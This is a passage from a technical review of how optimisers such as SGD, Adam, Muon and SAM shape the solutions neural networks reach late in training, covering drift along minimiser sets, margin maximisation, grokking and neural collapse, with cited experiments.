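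A stationary point need not be a minimum, and the result does not describe the path the weights take. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) derived an equation for this path over about 1/η² steps, for any kind of gradient noise, in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* Instead of the weights themselves, they track the point on the minimiser set that the weights would reach by following the gradient alone. Small gradient steps do not change this point, so only the noise can move it. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with tiny steps conserves u² − v², so this quantity identifies the point.

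The result is a stochastic differential equation, which describes steady movement combined with random movement. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, write it in the form

dζ = P( B^−½ Σ∥^½ dW − (1/2B) ∇³L[Σ̂] dt ),

where ζ is the point on the set, time t advances by η² per step, and P keeps the movement on the set. The first term is random wandering, driven by Σ∥, the part of the noise covariance that points along the set. The second term is the drift. Σ̂ is the covariance of the rest of the noise, with each entry divided by the sum of the two matching eigenvalues of H, because steep walls return the weights faster. The drift moves ζ in the direction that lowers tr(HΣ̂), with Σ̂ held fixed.

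What SGD lowers therefore depends on the noise. Under label noise, the covariance is σ²H, there is no noise along the set, and the equation reduces to

dζ/dt = −(σ²/4B) ∇tr(H),

with the gradient taken along the set. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, Li, Wang and Arora find that the drift lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues instead, while the weights also wander at random.

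In general, Σ̂ varies across parameter space, and the drift need not lower any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which SGD with ordinary batch noise cycles forever. The result that SGD lowers the trace therefore applies to label noise, and extending it to SGD in general requires further evidence about the noise.

The equation is exact only as the learning rate η goes to zero. Gu and colleagues gave the first bound on its error at a finite learning rate. The bound shrinks as η^0.25, apart from logarithmic factors, so making it ten times smaller requires a learning rate about ten thousand times smaller. The actual error may be much lower, but the theorem guarantees little at the learning rates people use.

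### Leaving a bad minimum

When a network fits its training data perfectly, batch noise vanishes along with the gradient, so plain SGD stops moving. Damian and colleagues used this to test whether label noise can change a network that already fits its data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from two starting points, both with 100% training accuracy. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The second came from training on random labels and then on the true ones, and had 48% test accuracy.

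They then continued training with SGD, giving each example a wrong label with probability 0.2. The trace fell and test accuracy rose. From the first solution, the network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD started from random weights, and from the second it came within 1%. Higher learning rates had a stronger effect, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that late training can undo a bad early choice, although the method changed the training targets as well as the noise.

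In some models, the drift provably removes the effect of the starting point. Li, Wang and Arora study a linear model with d coefficients, only κ of which are nonzero in the true answer. Each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights, so many different weight settings fit the data. From almost any start, SGD with label noise recovers the answer from about κ ln d examples, whereas gradient descent started from large weights needs about d. For d = 10,000 and κ = 50, that is roughly 460 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constants.

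*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a class of two-layer networks. With a small enough learning rate, SGD with label noise reaches the lowest trace anywhere on the zero-loss set from any starting point, in about 1/(η²σ²) steps times a logarithmic factor. Every neuron then responds identically to a given training input, regardless of what happened earlier in training. The proof requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples and an unusual activation function, such as x³ plus a multiple of x. In deeper networks, the drift could stop at a stationary point that depends on where it began.

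The drift also stays within one basin of the loss, because at a small learning rate a jump over a ridge takes exponentially long.

### Adam lowers a different measure

Li, Wen and Lyu extended the equation to Adam, and found that under label noise it lowers

tr(Diag(H)^½),

the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries of H. The difference comes from Adam's division by √s. At a perfect fit, label noise gives the gradient of weight j an average square of σ²Hⱼⱼ, so √s settles at σ√Hⱼⱼ. Dividing by this changes the drift from a sum of the terms ∇Hⱼⱼ to a sum of the terms ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ, and each of these equals 2∇√Hⱼⱼ. The drift can come to rest only where the new sum has zero slope along the minimiser set.

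In the running example, this measure is u + v, which is lowest at (1, 1), so Adam and SGD drift to the same place. They behave differently on the model f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ with one data point, which has inputs (1, 1) and target 1. The perfect fits form the circle u₁² + u₂² = 1, where the diagonal entries of H are 4u₁² and 4u₂².

The trace is 4 everywhere on the circle, so label noise does not make SGD drift along it. Adam's measure is 2|u₁| + 2|u₂|, which is 2 at (1, 0) and 2.83 at (√½, √½). From an uneven starting point, Adam therefore drifts towards the solution in which the smaller weight is zero. Unlike in the running example, perfect fits can disagree on new data here. For the new input (1, 0), the solution at (1, 0) predicts 1 and the solution at (√½, √½) predicts ½.

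Li, Wen and Lyu tested the prediction on the linear model with 10,000 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. They varied the number of training examples and trained the model with each optimiser, using label noise, until the losses settled. Adam's test loss dropped suddenly to near zero at about 420 examples, while SGD's fell more gradually. In this model, minimising the trace amounts to minimising the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Adam's measure corresponds to the sum of the square roots of those absolute values, which favours sparse answers more strongly.

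Li, Wen and Lyu also tried a family of optimisers between SGD and Adam, which divide by a smaller power of s, and one result does not fit this explanation well. With a power near zero, the theory gives a measure close to the trace, so the results should resemble SGD's, but even a small power produced the same sudden recovery as Adam. Each optimiser also ran from the start of training, so part of its advantage could come from the path to the minimiser set rather than the drift along it.

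Adam's tendency can be a disadvantage when the true answer is simple in a way that individual weights do not reveal. In a second test, networks of two and five layers had to recover a low-rank matrix, meaning one whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns. Such a matrix need not have any zero entries. Earlier work by Gatmiry and others had shown that a low trace favours low-rank answers in this problem. Adam sharply lowered its own measure while the trace stayed high, and it ended with a higher test loss than SGD at a similar training loss. Together, the two tests support the claim that the optimisers lower different measures, and neither measure is better for every task.

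The theory assumes that 1 − β₂, the share of s that Adam replaces at each step, is of order η², so that s changes about as slowly as the weights drift. In the matrix test, η was 0.001 and β₂ was 0.999, so 1 − β₂ was a thousand times η². The theory also leaves out weight decay, so it does not cover AdamW. The noise matters too. Li, Wen and Lyu cite an analysis of training over a shorter period, in which full-batch Adam (which has no minibatch noise) tends towards sharper solutions at typical settings.

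### A test in distributed training

Large training runs often split each batch among several workers. In ordinary parallel SGD, the workers average their gradients at every step. In local SGD, each worker takes several steps on its own copy of the weights before the workers average the copies, so they communicate less often. *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (2018) proposed post-local SGD, which starts with parallel SGD and switches to local SGD partway through, typically after the first cut in the learning rate. The paper reported that post-local SGD gave better test accuracy and found flatter minima than parallel SGD.

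Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to a stronger drift. Each worker uses a batch K times smaller, so its gradient noise has K times the variance and its drift is K times as strong. The drift points the same way on every worker, so averaging preserves it, while the random movements along the set largely cancel. Local SGD therefore drifts up to K times as fast as parallel SGD with the full batch, with no more random movement.

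The full gain requires enough local steps for the noise to build up between averages. For a direction of curvature λ, the drift is multiplied by

1 + (K − 1)ψ(2ηJλ), with ψ(x) = (e^−x − 1 + x)/x,

where ψ rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. With 32 workers, η = 0.5 and J = 750, the multiplier is about 10 at λ = 0.001, 28 at λ = 0.01 and almost 32 at λ = 1.

In the main experiments, SGD and local SGD continued from the same SGD checkpoint, at the same learning rate and for the same number of epochs. Gu and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with 32 workers and a total batch size of 4,096, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 256 workers and a total batch size of 8,192. At the learning rate that was best for SGD, local SGD was 1.1 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 with 750 local steps, and 0.3 points more accurate on ImageNet with 26 local steps.

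Parallel SGD has worse test accuracy than local SGD even when stopped early, at a higher training loss. Gu and colleagues therefore reject the simpler explanation that local SGD overfits less because it fits the training data less closely. They also continued SGD on CIFAR-10 for another 3,000 epochs at various learning rates, and no run matched the test accuracy of local SGD at η = 0.32.

The theory also helps settle a dispute about when to switch to local SGD. The original experiments favoured switching at the first learning-rate cut, although on ImageNet the gain was sometimes only 0.1%. Ortiz and colleagues (2021) found that switching this early could reduce accuracy on ImageNet, and suggested switching as late as possible because the benefit was short-lived. According to Gu and colleagues, local SGD needs both a small learning rate and enough steps for the drift, so a switch can come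 too early, while the learning rate is still too high, or too late.

They also explain why the benefit tends to vanish after the next learning rate cut. The drift multiplier depends on ηJ, so cutting η without raising J reduces it. In one CIFAR-10 run with J = 24, the advantage shrank when η fell from 0.16 to 0.016, which took ηJ from 3.8 to 0.38. Raising J to 900 at that point preserved the advantage.

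Label noise allows a more exact test because it causes no random movement along the set of minima, only drift. The drift speed is proportional to the square of the learning rate η, so SGD should match local SGD with many local steps if its learning rate is √K times higher, where K is the number of workers. With four workers, SGD needs twice the learning rate. In a VGG-16 network, SGD at η = 0.01 reached about the same test accuracy as local SGD at η = 0.005.

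These experiments show that changing the training method after the network has largely fitted its data can improve the result, and that the improvement depends on η, J and time as the drift equation predicts. They give less direct evidence that lower sharpness causes the higher accuracy. Gu and colleagues state the link between stronger drift and better accuracy as a hypothesis, and do not prove that local SGD must generalise better.

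### Whether real runs last long enough

The drift needs noise that persists when the network fits its data. Label noise provides this by design. Random image crops and flips can also provide it, since the network keeps receiving slightly new inputs. Without such a source, the drift slows as the training loss falls.

The drift also needs time, on the order of B/(η²σ²) steps in the label-noise equation. Setting σ to 1 gives a rough estimate for an image classifier, though the real figure could differ greatly. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. At η = 0.1, the estimate for the drift is 12,800 steps, which fits well within the run. At η = 0.001, it is 128 million steps, so the run ends long before the weights have moved appreciably.

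We can apply the same estimate to Gu and colleagues' experiments. At the learning rates that were best for SGD, local SGD reduces the required number of steps by a factor of up to K.

| | Steps after the switch | Estimate for SGD | Estimate for local SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, η = 0.5 | 3,000 | 16,000 | 500 |
| ImageNet, η = 0.064 | 7,800 | 2,000,000 | 7,800 |

By these figures, SGD had too little time to drift far on either dataset. Local SGD had ample time on CIFAR-10 but barely enough on ImageNet, which could explain its smaller gain on ImageNet. Two cases with unknown constants are not enough to confirm this explanation.

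Common training techniques can speed up the drift. Damian and colleagues prove that momentum of 0.9 strengthens the penalty on sharpness tenfold. Gu and colleagues cite a result that using weight decay with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, cuts the time from about 1/η² steps to (1/η) log(1/η). At η = 0.01, that is about 460 steps instead of 10,000. Their own networks used both weight decay and normalisation layers, so the estimates in the table may be much too long.

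Lowering the learning rate slows the drift along the minimiser set, because the drift speed is proportional to η². A decay phase in which the rate falls linearly to zero produces only a third of the drift that the same number of steps at the peak rate would. If the loss is near zero throughout a run and the last 20% is such a decay phase, that phase contributes about 8% of the total drift.

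## Late training of classifiers, where the loss never reaches its minimum

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, making its weights larger is usually enough to lower this loss further, so there is no set of minimisers for the optimiser to reach or drift along. Without weight decay, the weights grow indefinitely, and the implicit bias concerns the direction in which they grow. In this section, the late phase means training after the network has classified every training example correctly, whatever the learning rate.

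Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (w₁, w₂) and one training example, with input x = (2, 1) and label +1. Its output is u = 2w₁ + w₂, the sign of u is its prediction, and the loss is log(1 + e^−u), the two-class form of cross-entropy. Any w with u > 0 classifies the example correctly, and multiplying that w by 10 lowers the loss without changing the prediction for any input. However, the loss is above zero at every finite w.

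To compare directions, researchers use the margin. For examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ = ±1, it is

min over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖.

If ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of w, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that a larger margin gives a stronger theoretical guarantee on new data.

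### Gradient descent and the ℓ2 margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term eventually swamps the second, so the final direction does not depend on the starting point, or on the learning rate if it is small enough for training to converge.

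This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its output. If two examples have outputs 10 and 12, the first counts about 7 times as much. Once the weights have doubled, the outputs are 20 and 24, and the first counts about 55 times as much. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the weights grow in the direction that keeps the boundary as far from those examples as possible.

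With the single example (2, 1), every gradient descent step is a multiple of (2, 1). Starting from (0, 2) with η = 0.1, the weights turn towards the direction of (2, 1) as follows.

| Steps | Weights | Angle from (2, 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | 63° | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | (1.7, 2.8) | 33° | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | (4.4, 4.2) | 17° | 0.000002 |
| 10¹² | (10, 7) | 8° | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

In general, the loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only like 1/log t. Because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand, the gap only halves between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. Changing the loss function does not help much. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that with a fixed step size, the usual exponentially tailed losses already give the best rate within a large family.

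Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss can rise while the error falls because growing weights increase the loss on examples the network still misclassifies. But most of the improvement came before the network had fitted its training data. By epoch 400 the training error was 0.07% and the validation error 9.1%, and another 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

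### From linear models to networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) define the normalised margin of a homogeneous network as its smallest output on any training example, signed so that positive means correct, divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of weights. They prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases.

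They also prove that any direction the weights approach is a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum. It need not have the largest margin, even among nearby directions. The starting point can therefore still affect a network's final direction, though not a linear classifier's.

The margin grows slowly in networks too. In a network that Lyu and Li trained on MNIST at a fixed learning rate, the margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which slows the margin's growth.

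Lyu and Li's proof covers ReLU networks only when the steps are infinitesimal, because its finite-step version requires smooth activations. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) extends the result to ReLU-type networks trained with random batches and a constant step size. It shows that, if the network keeps classifying the data correctly with a positive normalised margin, the direction of the weights converges to the set of critical points of that margin.

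### Each optimiser has its own margin

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount η, up or down, whichever lowers the loss. With the example (2, 1), it increases both weights equally, so the direction of w approaches (1, 1). This direction has the largest margin if we measure the size of w by its largest absolute entry, the ℓ∞ norm.

| Direction | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 |
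| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 |

The two classifiers can disagree on new data. For the input (1, −1.5), the weights (2, 1) give an output of 0.5 and (1, 1) give −0.5. Sign descent also approaches its final direction much sooner, because its steps do not shrink with the gradient. From (0, 2) with η = 0.1, it reaches (100, 102) after 1,000 steps, within 1° of (1, 1).

Gradient descent and sign descent are both forms of steepest descent, which means they take the step that lowers the loss fastest among steps of a given size. Gradient descent measures size by the ℓ2 norm and sign descent by the ℓ∞ norm. Muon without momentum uses the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. To see how all three differ, suppose the weights and the input are 2 × 2 matrices, and the output is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For an input with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the weights grow in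 these directions.

| Optimiser | Norm | Rows of the weight matrix, up to scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (3, 1), (1, 3) |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (1, 1), (1, 1) |
| Muon | spectral | (1, 0), (0, 1) |

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe, 2025) proves that, for homogeneous networks, any steepest-descent method with infinitesimal steps increases a soft version of the margin defined by its own norm once the network has fitted the data. It proves convergence to ordinary KKT points only for norms whose square is smooth, which excludes the ℓ∞ norm. The paper names margins after the dual norm, so its "ℓ1 margin" is the ℓ∞ margin here.

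Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, reach KKT points for the ℓ∞ and spectral norms too, and allow momentum. Adam without its stability constant increases the ℓ∞ margin. Muon's margin uses the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. If Adam trains the remaining weights, as is usual, the relevant norm is the larger of

(η_Adam/η_Muon) × Muon's norm and the ℓ∞ norm of Adam's weights,

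so the ratio of the two learning rates affects which solution counts as best. These proofs assume a smooth network, a decaying learning rate and weights whose direction converges. The first assumption excludes ordinary ReLU networks.

Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits and stopped every optimiser at a loss of 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent had the largest ℓ2 margin, Signum (sign descent with momentum) and Adam had the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon had the largest spectral margin. The ordering was the same with ReLU. Because the runs ended at equal loss, this is good evidence that the optimisers reach different solutions, but it does not show which solution predicts best. The result also does not carry over directly to Muon in language models, because their pretraining never fits every token.

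### Adam's stability constant and batch size

Adam's update rule includes a stability constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. While the gradients are much larger than ε, the constant has little effect, and Adam on the full dataset behaves like sign descent. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink. Once they are far below ε, Adam divides every weight's step by almost the same number and behaves like gradient descent.

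Earlier work showed that Adam with a positive ε eventually maximises the ℓ2 margin. But *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam without ε maximises the ℓ∞ margin, and does so in polynomial time for many decaying learning rates.

For the example (2, 1), the second stage is far slower than the first. Suppose an idealised Adam, with no memory of earlier gradients, starts from (0, 0) with η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. After 6,000 steps it reaches about (6, 6), where the gradient is about the size of ε. It then moves in the direction (2, 1), but more and more slowly. The weights take about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps to turn even as far as the direction (3, 2).

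*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves a general version for full-batch Adam with a learning rate proportional to t^−a. When a is between 1/3 and 1, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after about (log 1/ε)^(1/(1−a)) steps. For a = ½ and ε = 10⁻⁸, that is about 340 steps, ignoring constants. The number of steps needed to come within a fixed distance of the largest ℓ2 margin grows as a power of 1/ε for these values of a, and is exponential in a power of 1/ε when a = 1.

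They tested this on eight synthetic datasets of 64 examples each. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, 83% of the gap between the best ℓ2 margin and the ℓ2 margin of the ℓ∞ solution remained when Adam's updates differed from rescaled gradients by only about 6%. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same order of events in a small network trained on two MNIST digits. Adam at its default settings first raised the ℓ∞ margin, and began to favour the ℓ2 margin only at losses below 10⁻⁷. The ℓ∞ margin therefore better describes full-batch runs of ordinary length.

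Adam can maximise a different margin when batches are small. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, constructed datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the largest ℓ2 margin, even without ε. This can happen when the entries of each input differ only in sign. The squared gradient of a single example is then the same for every weight, so Adam divides all the weights' steps by the same number. In general, which margin Adam maximises depends on the data, but Signum maximises the ℓ∞ margin at any batch size.

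### Switching once the data are fitted

Tsilivis and colleagues also changed the optimiser after fitting the training data. They generated labels with a small, sparse ReLU network and trained wider networks to reproduce them. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, suits this task because it favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Networks trained with it throughout often predicted new data well. Switching to it after gradient descent had reached 100% training accuracy barely improved test accuracy, and switching to sign descent left test accuracy about the same or slightly lower.

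The paper concludes that early training matters more for generalisation in this setup. However, the runs that switched to coordinate descent ended with a smaller margin, of the kind coordinate descent favours, than the runs that stayed with gradient descent. The late switch therefore did not reproduce the benefit of using coordinate descent throughout, but the experiment cannot show whether a larger margin would have helped.

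### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data but predicts new data poorly until much later, when its test accuracy suddenly rises. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to a change from one implicit bias to another. The theory covers homogeneous networks trained from large initial weights, of scale α, with a small weight decay λ.

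Because the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction alters the outputs enough to fit the data. The network then acts like a linear model on features fixed at the start, called a kernel predictor. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to e^−λt. After about (log α)/λ, their scale has fallen to around 1, and a tiny change in direction is no longer enough to fit the data. The direction then changes substantially, and the network approaches a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, or of the minimum-norm problem in regression.

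Lyu and colleagues demonstrated grokking in a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 97, using 40% of all pairs of numbers. The network reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps, while its test accuracy stayed close to chance. After about ten times as many steps, the test accuracy jumped to 100%. Larger initial weights or a smaller weight decay delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised in the end, but gradually.

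The late solution is better than the early one only if it suits the data. The authors show this with a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights, where the early bias favours a large ℓ2 margin and the late bias favours sparse coefficients. When only 3 of 100,000 true coefficients were nonzero, test accuracy rose to 100% late in training. But when the data were generated to have a large ℓ2 margin, test accuracy first reached 100% and then fell nearly to chance (50%). Fan and Szepesvári point out that Adam's slow change from one margin to the other could also help or harm, depending on the data.

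If the second stage does help, it would be useful to shorten it. Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, propose fitting the data first without weight decay, then switching to weight decay with momentum

β = 1 − 2√(λη).

This setting shrinks the weights along flat directions as fast as momentum can without overshooting. On a quadratic approximation to the loss, it cuts the number of steps from about 1/(λη) to about 1/√(λη). With λ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.002, the values Lyu and colleagues used for modular addition, the number falls from 5 million to about 2,200. The method also converged faster than standard optimisers on modular addition within a fixed budget.

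The case for small weights in general is weaker. Muscarnera and colleagues report that, among networks that fitted their data, test loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose roughly as the cube of the weight norm. They varied the norm by changing the scale of the initial weights, which also changes early training, so small norms may not have caused the lower losses.

### Neural collapse depends on the optimiser

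Neural collapse is a pattern that can appear in a classifier's last layer after the classifier has fitted the training data. The inputs to that layer cluster tightly around one mean per class, the class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's weight vector lines up with its mean. Most theory left out the optimiser, which suggested that collapse would occur with any optimiser.

In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in about 3,900 runs. They trained two types of convolutional network on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and varied the learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The main runs lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate was cut tenfold after one third and two thirds of training. They compared coupled weight decay, which enters through the gradient, with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the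 weights directly. Optimisers with decoupled decay have names ending in W.

They report these final values for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Optimiser | Sum of class weights | Spread within classes | Departure from equal angles | Mismatch of weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
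| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

The first measure is the squared length of the sum of all the class weight vectors, divided by the number of classes. It must approach zero for full collapse. Under cross-entropy, the gradients for the classes always add to zero. For example, if the predicted probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first class is correct, the gradients are proportional to −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. SGD therefore changes the sum of the weight vectors only through weight decay, which shrinks it exponentially. Sign descent replaces the three numbers with −1, 1 and 1, which add to 1, so the sum of the weight vectors can grow.

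Zhao and colleagues prove, for a simplified model trained by sign descent, that this measure stays above zero with decoupled decay. With coupled decay, it first rises, then falls to zero as the learning rate falls. This fits the difference between Adam and AdamW. For SGD, they prove that both forms of decay bring the measure to zero, so the gap between SGD and SGDW probably comes from how fast each one reduces it. Momentum accumulates coupled decay along with the gradient, so at a momentum of 0.9 the same λ is about ten times as strong as with decoupled decay.

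The optimisers differed from the first step, so these results do not isolate the effect of the late phase. They do show that solutions with nearly the same loss can differ in geometry. Two SGD runs that differed only in momentum (0.7 and 0.9) ended with almost exactly the same training loss but considerably different collapse measures.

### The late fall in sharpness

For the example (2, 1), the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is 5p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. It is 1.25 at w = (0, 0) and approaches zero as p approaches 1. With gradient descent, the sharpness eventually falls at the same 1/t rate as the loss. In a deep network, growing weights make the outputs more sensitive to the weights, which pushes the sharpness up, but this effect grows only like a power of log t.

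*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements in which sharpness rose early in training and fell close to convergence. The paper's own cross-entropy runs on CIFAR-10 show that training can end before sharpness falls. In a small convolutional network trained for 50 epochs with randomly altered images, sharpness rose to near 2/η, the limit for gradient descent with learning rate η.

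Under squared loss, a large learning rate permanently excludes the sharpest perfect fits. Under cross-entropy, sharpness falls as the weights grow, so any direction that separates the data becomes flat enough for gradient descent to be stable once the weights are large enough. Instability can still redirect the weights earlier in training, but it cannot rule out a final direction.

It also makes sharpness hard to compare between classifiers. The weights (2, 1) and (4, 2) make identical predictions, but their sharpness is 0.033 and 0.00023, which differ by a factor of nearly 150. One optimiser can therefore appear to have found a much flatter solution than another merely because it drove the training loss lower.

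## Experiments that change the optimiser late in image training

Researchers have tested how much the end of training matters by switching optimisers partway through a run and comparing the result with runs that kept one optimiser throughout. If two runs are identical up to the switch, any difference between the final networks must come from the training after it. Here, the late phase means the period when the training loss is already low, unless an experiment defines it by the learning-rate schedule.

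### A few final epochs of SAM

Within each set of runs, Zhou and colleagues used the same initial random weights, the same batches in the same order, the same number of epochs and the same hyperparameters. They varied only the epoch at which SAM replaced SGD, from the start of training (a full SAM run) to the end (a full SGD run).

Zhou and colleagues also left out the late learning-rate cut that standard recipes for these networks include. The learning rate limits the sharpness, so a late cut would have interfered with comparisons between switching epochs. Their main example is WideResNet-16-8, an image classifier with 16 layers and eight times the usual width, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.02 at epoch 60 and to 0.004 at epoch 120, then stayed there, so a switch at epoch 175 changed only the optimiser.

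One to five final epochs of SAM brought this network's test error, test loss and sharpness close to those of a full SAM run. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 behaved similarly on CIFAR-10, as did a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The results appear as plots of means and standard deviations over three to five random seeds, without exact figures. In these plots, the gap to full SAM becomes negligible as soon as SAM's share of the training rises above zero. Late SAM also came close to the test performance of full SAM in vision transformers trained with Adam before the switch, but Zhou and colleagues could not measure the sharpness of these networks.

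Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs. The test error was 4.75% with SGD and 3.94% with SAM, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.09 points, so SAM's whole benefit was about 0.8 percentage points. SAM also ended at a higher training loss than SGD, 0.0034 against 0.0013. Under cross-entropy, a lower training loss can by itself make a classifier look flatter, so this difference would make SAM's solution look sharper. If Zhou and colleagues' runs followed the same pattern, their measurements would understate how much SAM reduces sharpness.

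Switching optimisers during a run isolates the effect of timing much better than comparing separately tuned runs. However, the SGD runs omitted the usual final cut in the learning rate, which might have lowered their test error too, so the experiments do not show that late SAM is the best use of the final epochs. The main experiments also compare only SGD with SAM, on small photographs.

### Switching back from SAM to SGD

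Zhou and colleagues tested whether using SAM early in training affects the final solution by starting with SAM and finishing with SGD. When SAM was used for the first 80% of the run, test error and sharpness still differed substantially from those of full SAM. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the gap stayed substantial until SAM's share of the run exceeded about 60%.

They also varied SAM's displacement ρ from 0.02 to 0.2. In full SAM runs, a larger ρ gave better test results. In runs that finished with SGD, ρ made no significant difference, even when SAM covered the first 80% of training.

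Zhou and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full gradients and η = 0.01, where gradient descent's sharpness limit is 200. With SAM, the sharpness settled far below 200. When they switched to gradient descent after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, the sharpness quickly rose to about 200 each time and oscillated there. Progressive sharpening resumed once training no longer held the sharpness down, as it did after the learning-rate cut in Cohen, Kaur and colleagues' experiment.

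Andriushchenko and Flammarion had also tried switching between SAM and SGD in both directions. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with SAM for up to the first 70% of training and SGD for the rest did no better than networks trained with SGD throughout. But networks that switched to SGD for only about the last 10% kept SAM's benefit.

The two sets of results are compatible if SGD takes time to undo SAM's effect. SAM's stability limit is stricter than SGD's, so any minimum that is stable for SAM is also stable for SGD. Instability therefore cannot explain why SGD leaves such a minimum. The sharpness has to rise for another reason, such as progressive sharpening, which may be slow when the loss and gradients are tiny. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover SAM in early training.

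Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer a different explanation, based on the linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights. In this model, SAM acts like starting from smaller initial weights, which favours sparse solutions. The effect grows with ρ and with the training loss summed over all SAM steps. Once this sum is large, a short period of SGD cannot reduce it, so the benefit survives. But the loss is highest at the start of training, so early SAM steps should contribute most to the sum. The model therefore does not explain why using SAM for the first 70% of a run left no benefit on CIFAR-100.

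It also predicts that a few epochs at low loss will have only a weak effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did find that using SAM for about the last 10% of training clearly lowered test error, but they used a larger ρ than usual. Zhou and colleagues got this effect with the standard value of 0.05.

### Why a few epochs could be enough

In the label-noise equation, SGD takes about 1/η² steps to drift along the set of minima, or 62,500 steps at η = 0.004, ignoring constants. Five epochs on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128 take about 2,000 steps. If late SAM changes the solution in that time, it must move the weights faster than this drift does.

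Zhou and colleagues propose that SAM escapes from the minimum SGD found, stays in the same valley, ends at a flatter minimum and converges there quickly. The escape follows from a stability limit. With H the Hessian, B the batch size and γ the alignment between gradient noise and steep directions, they prove that SAM can stay only at minima with

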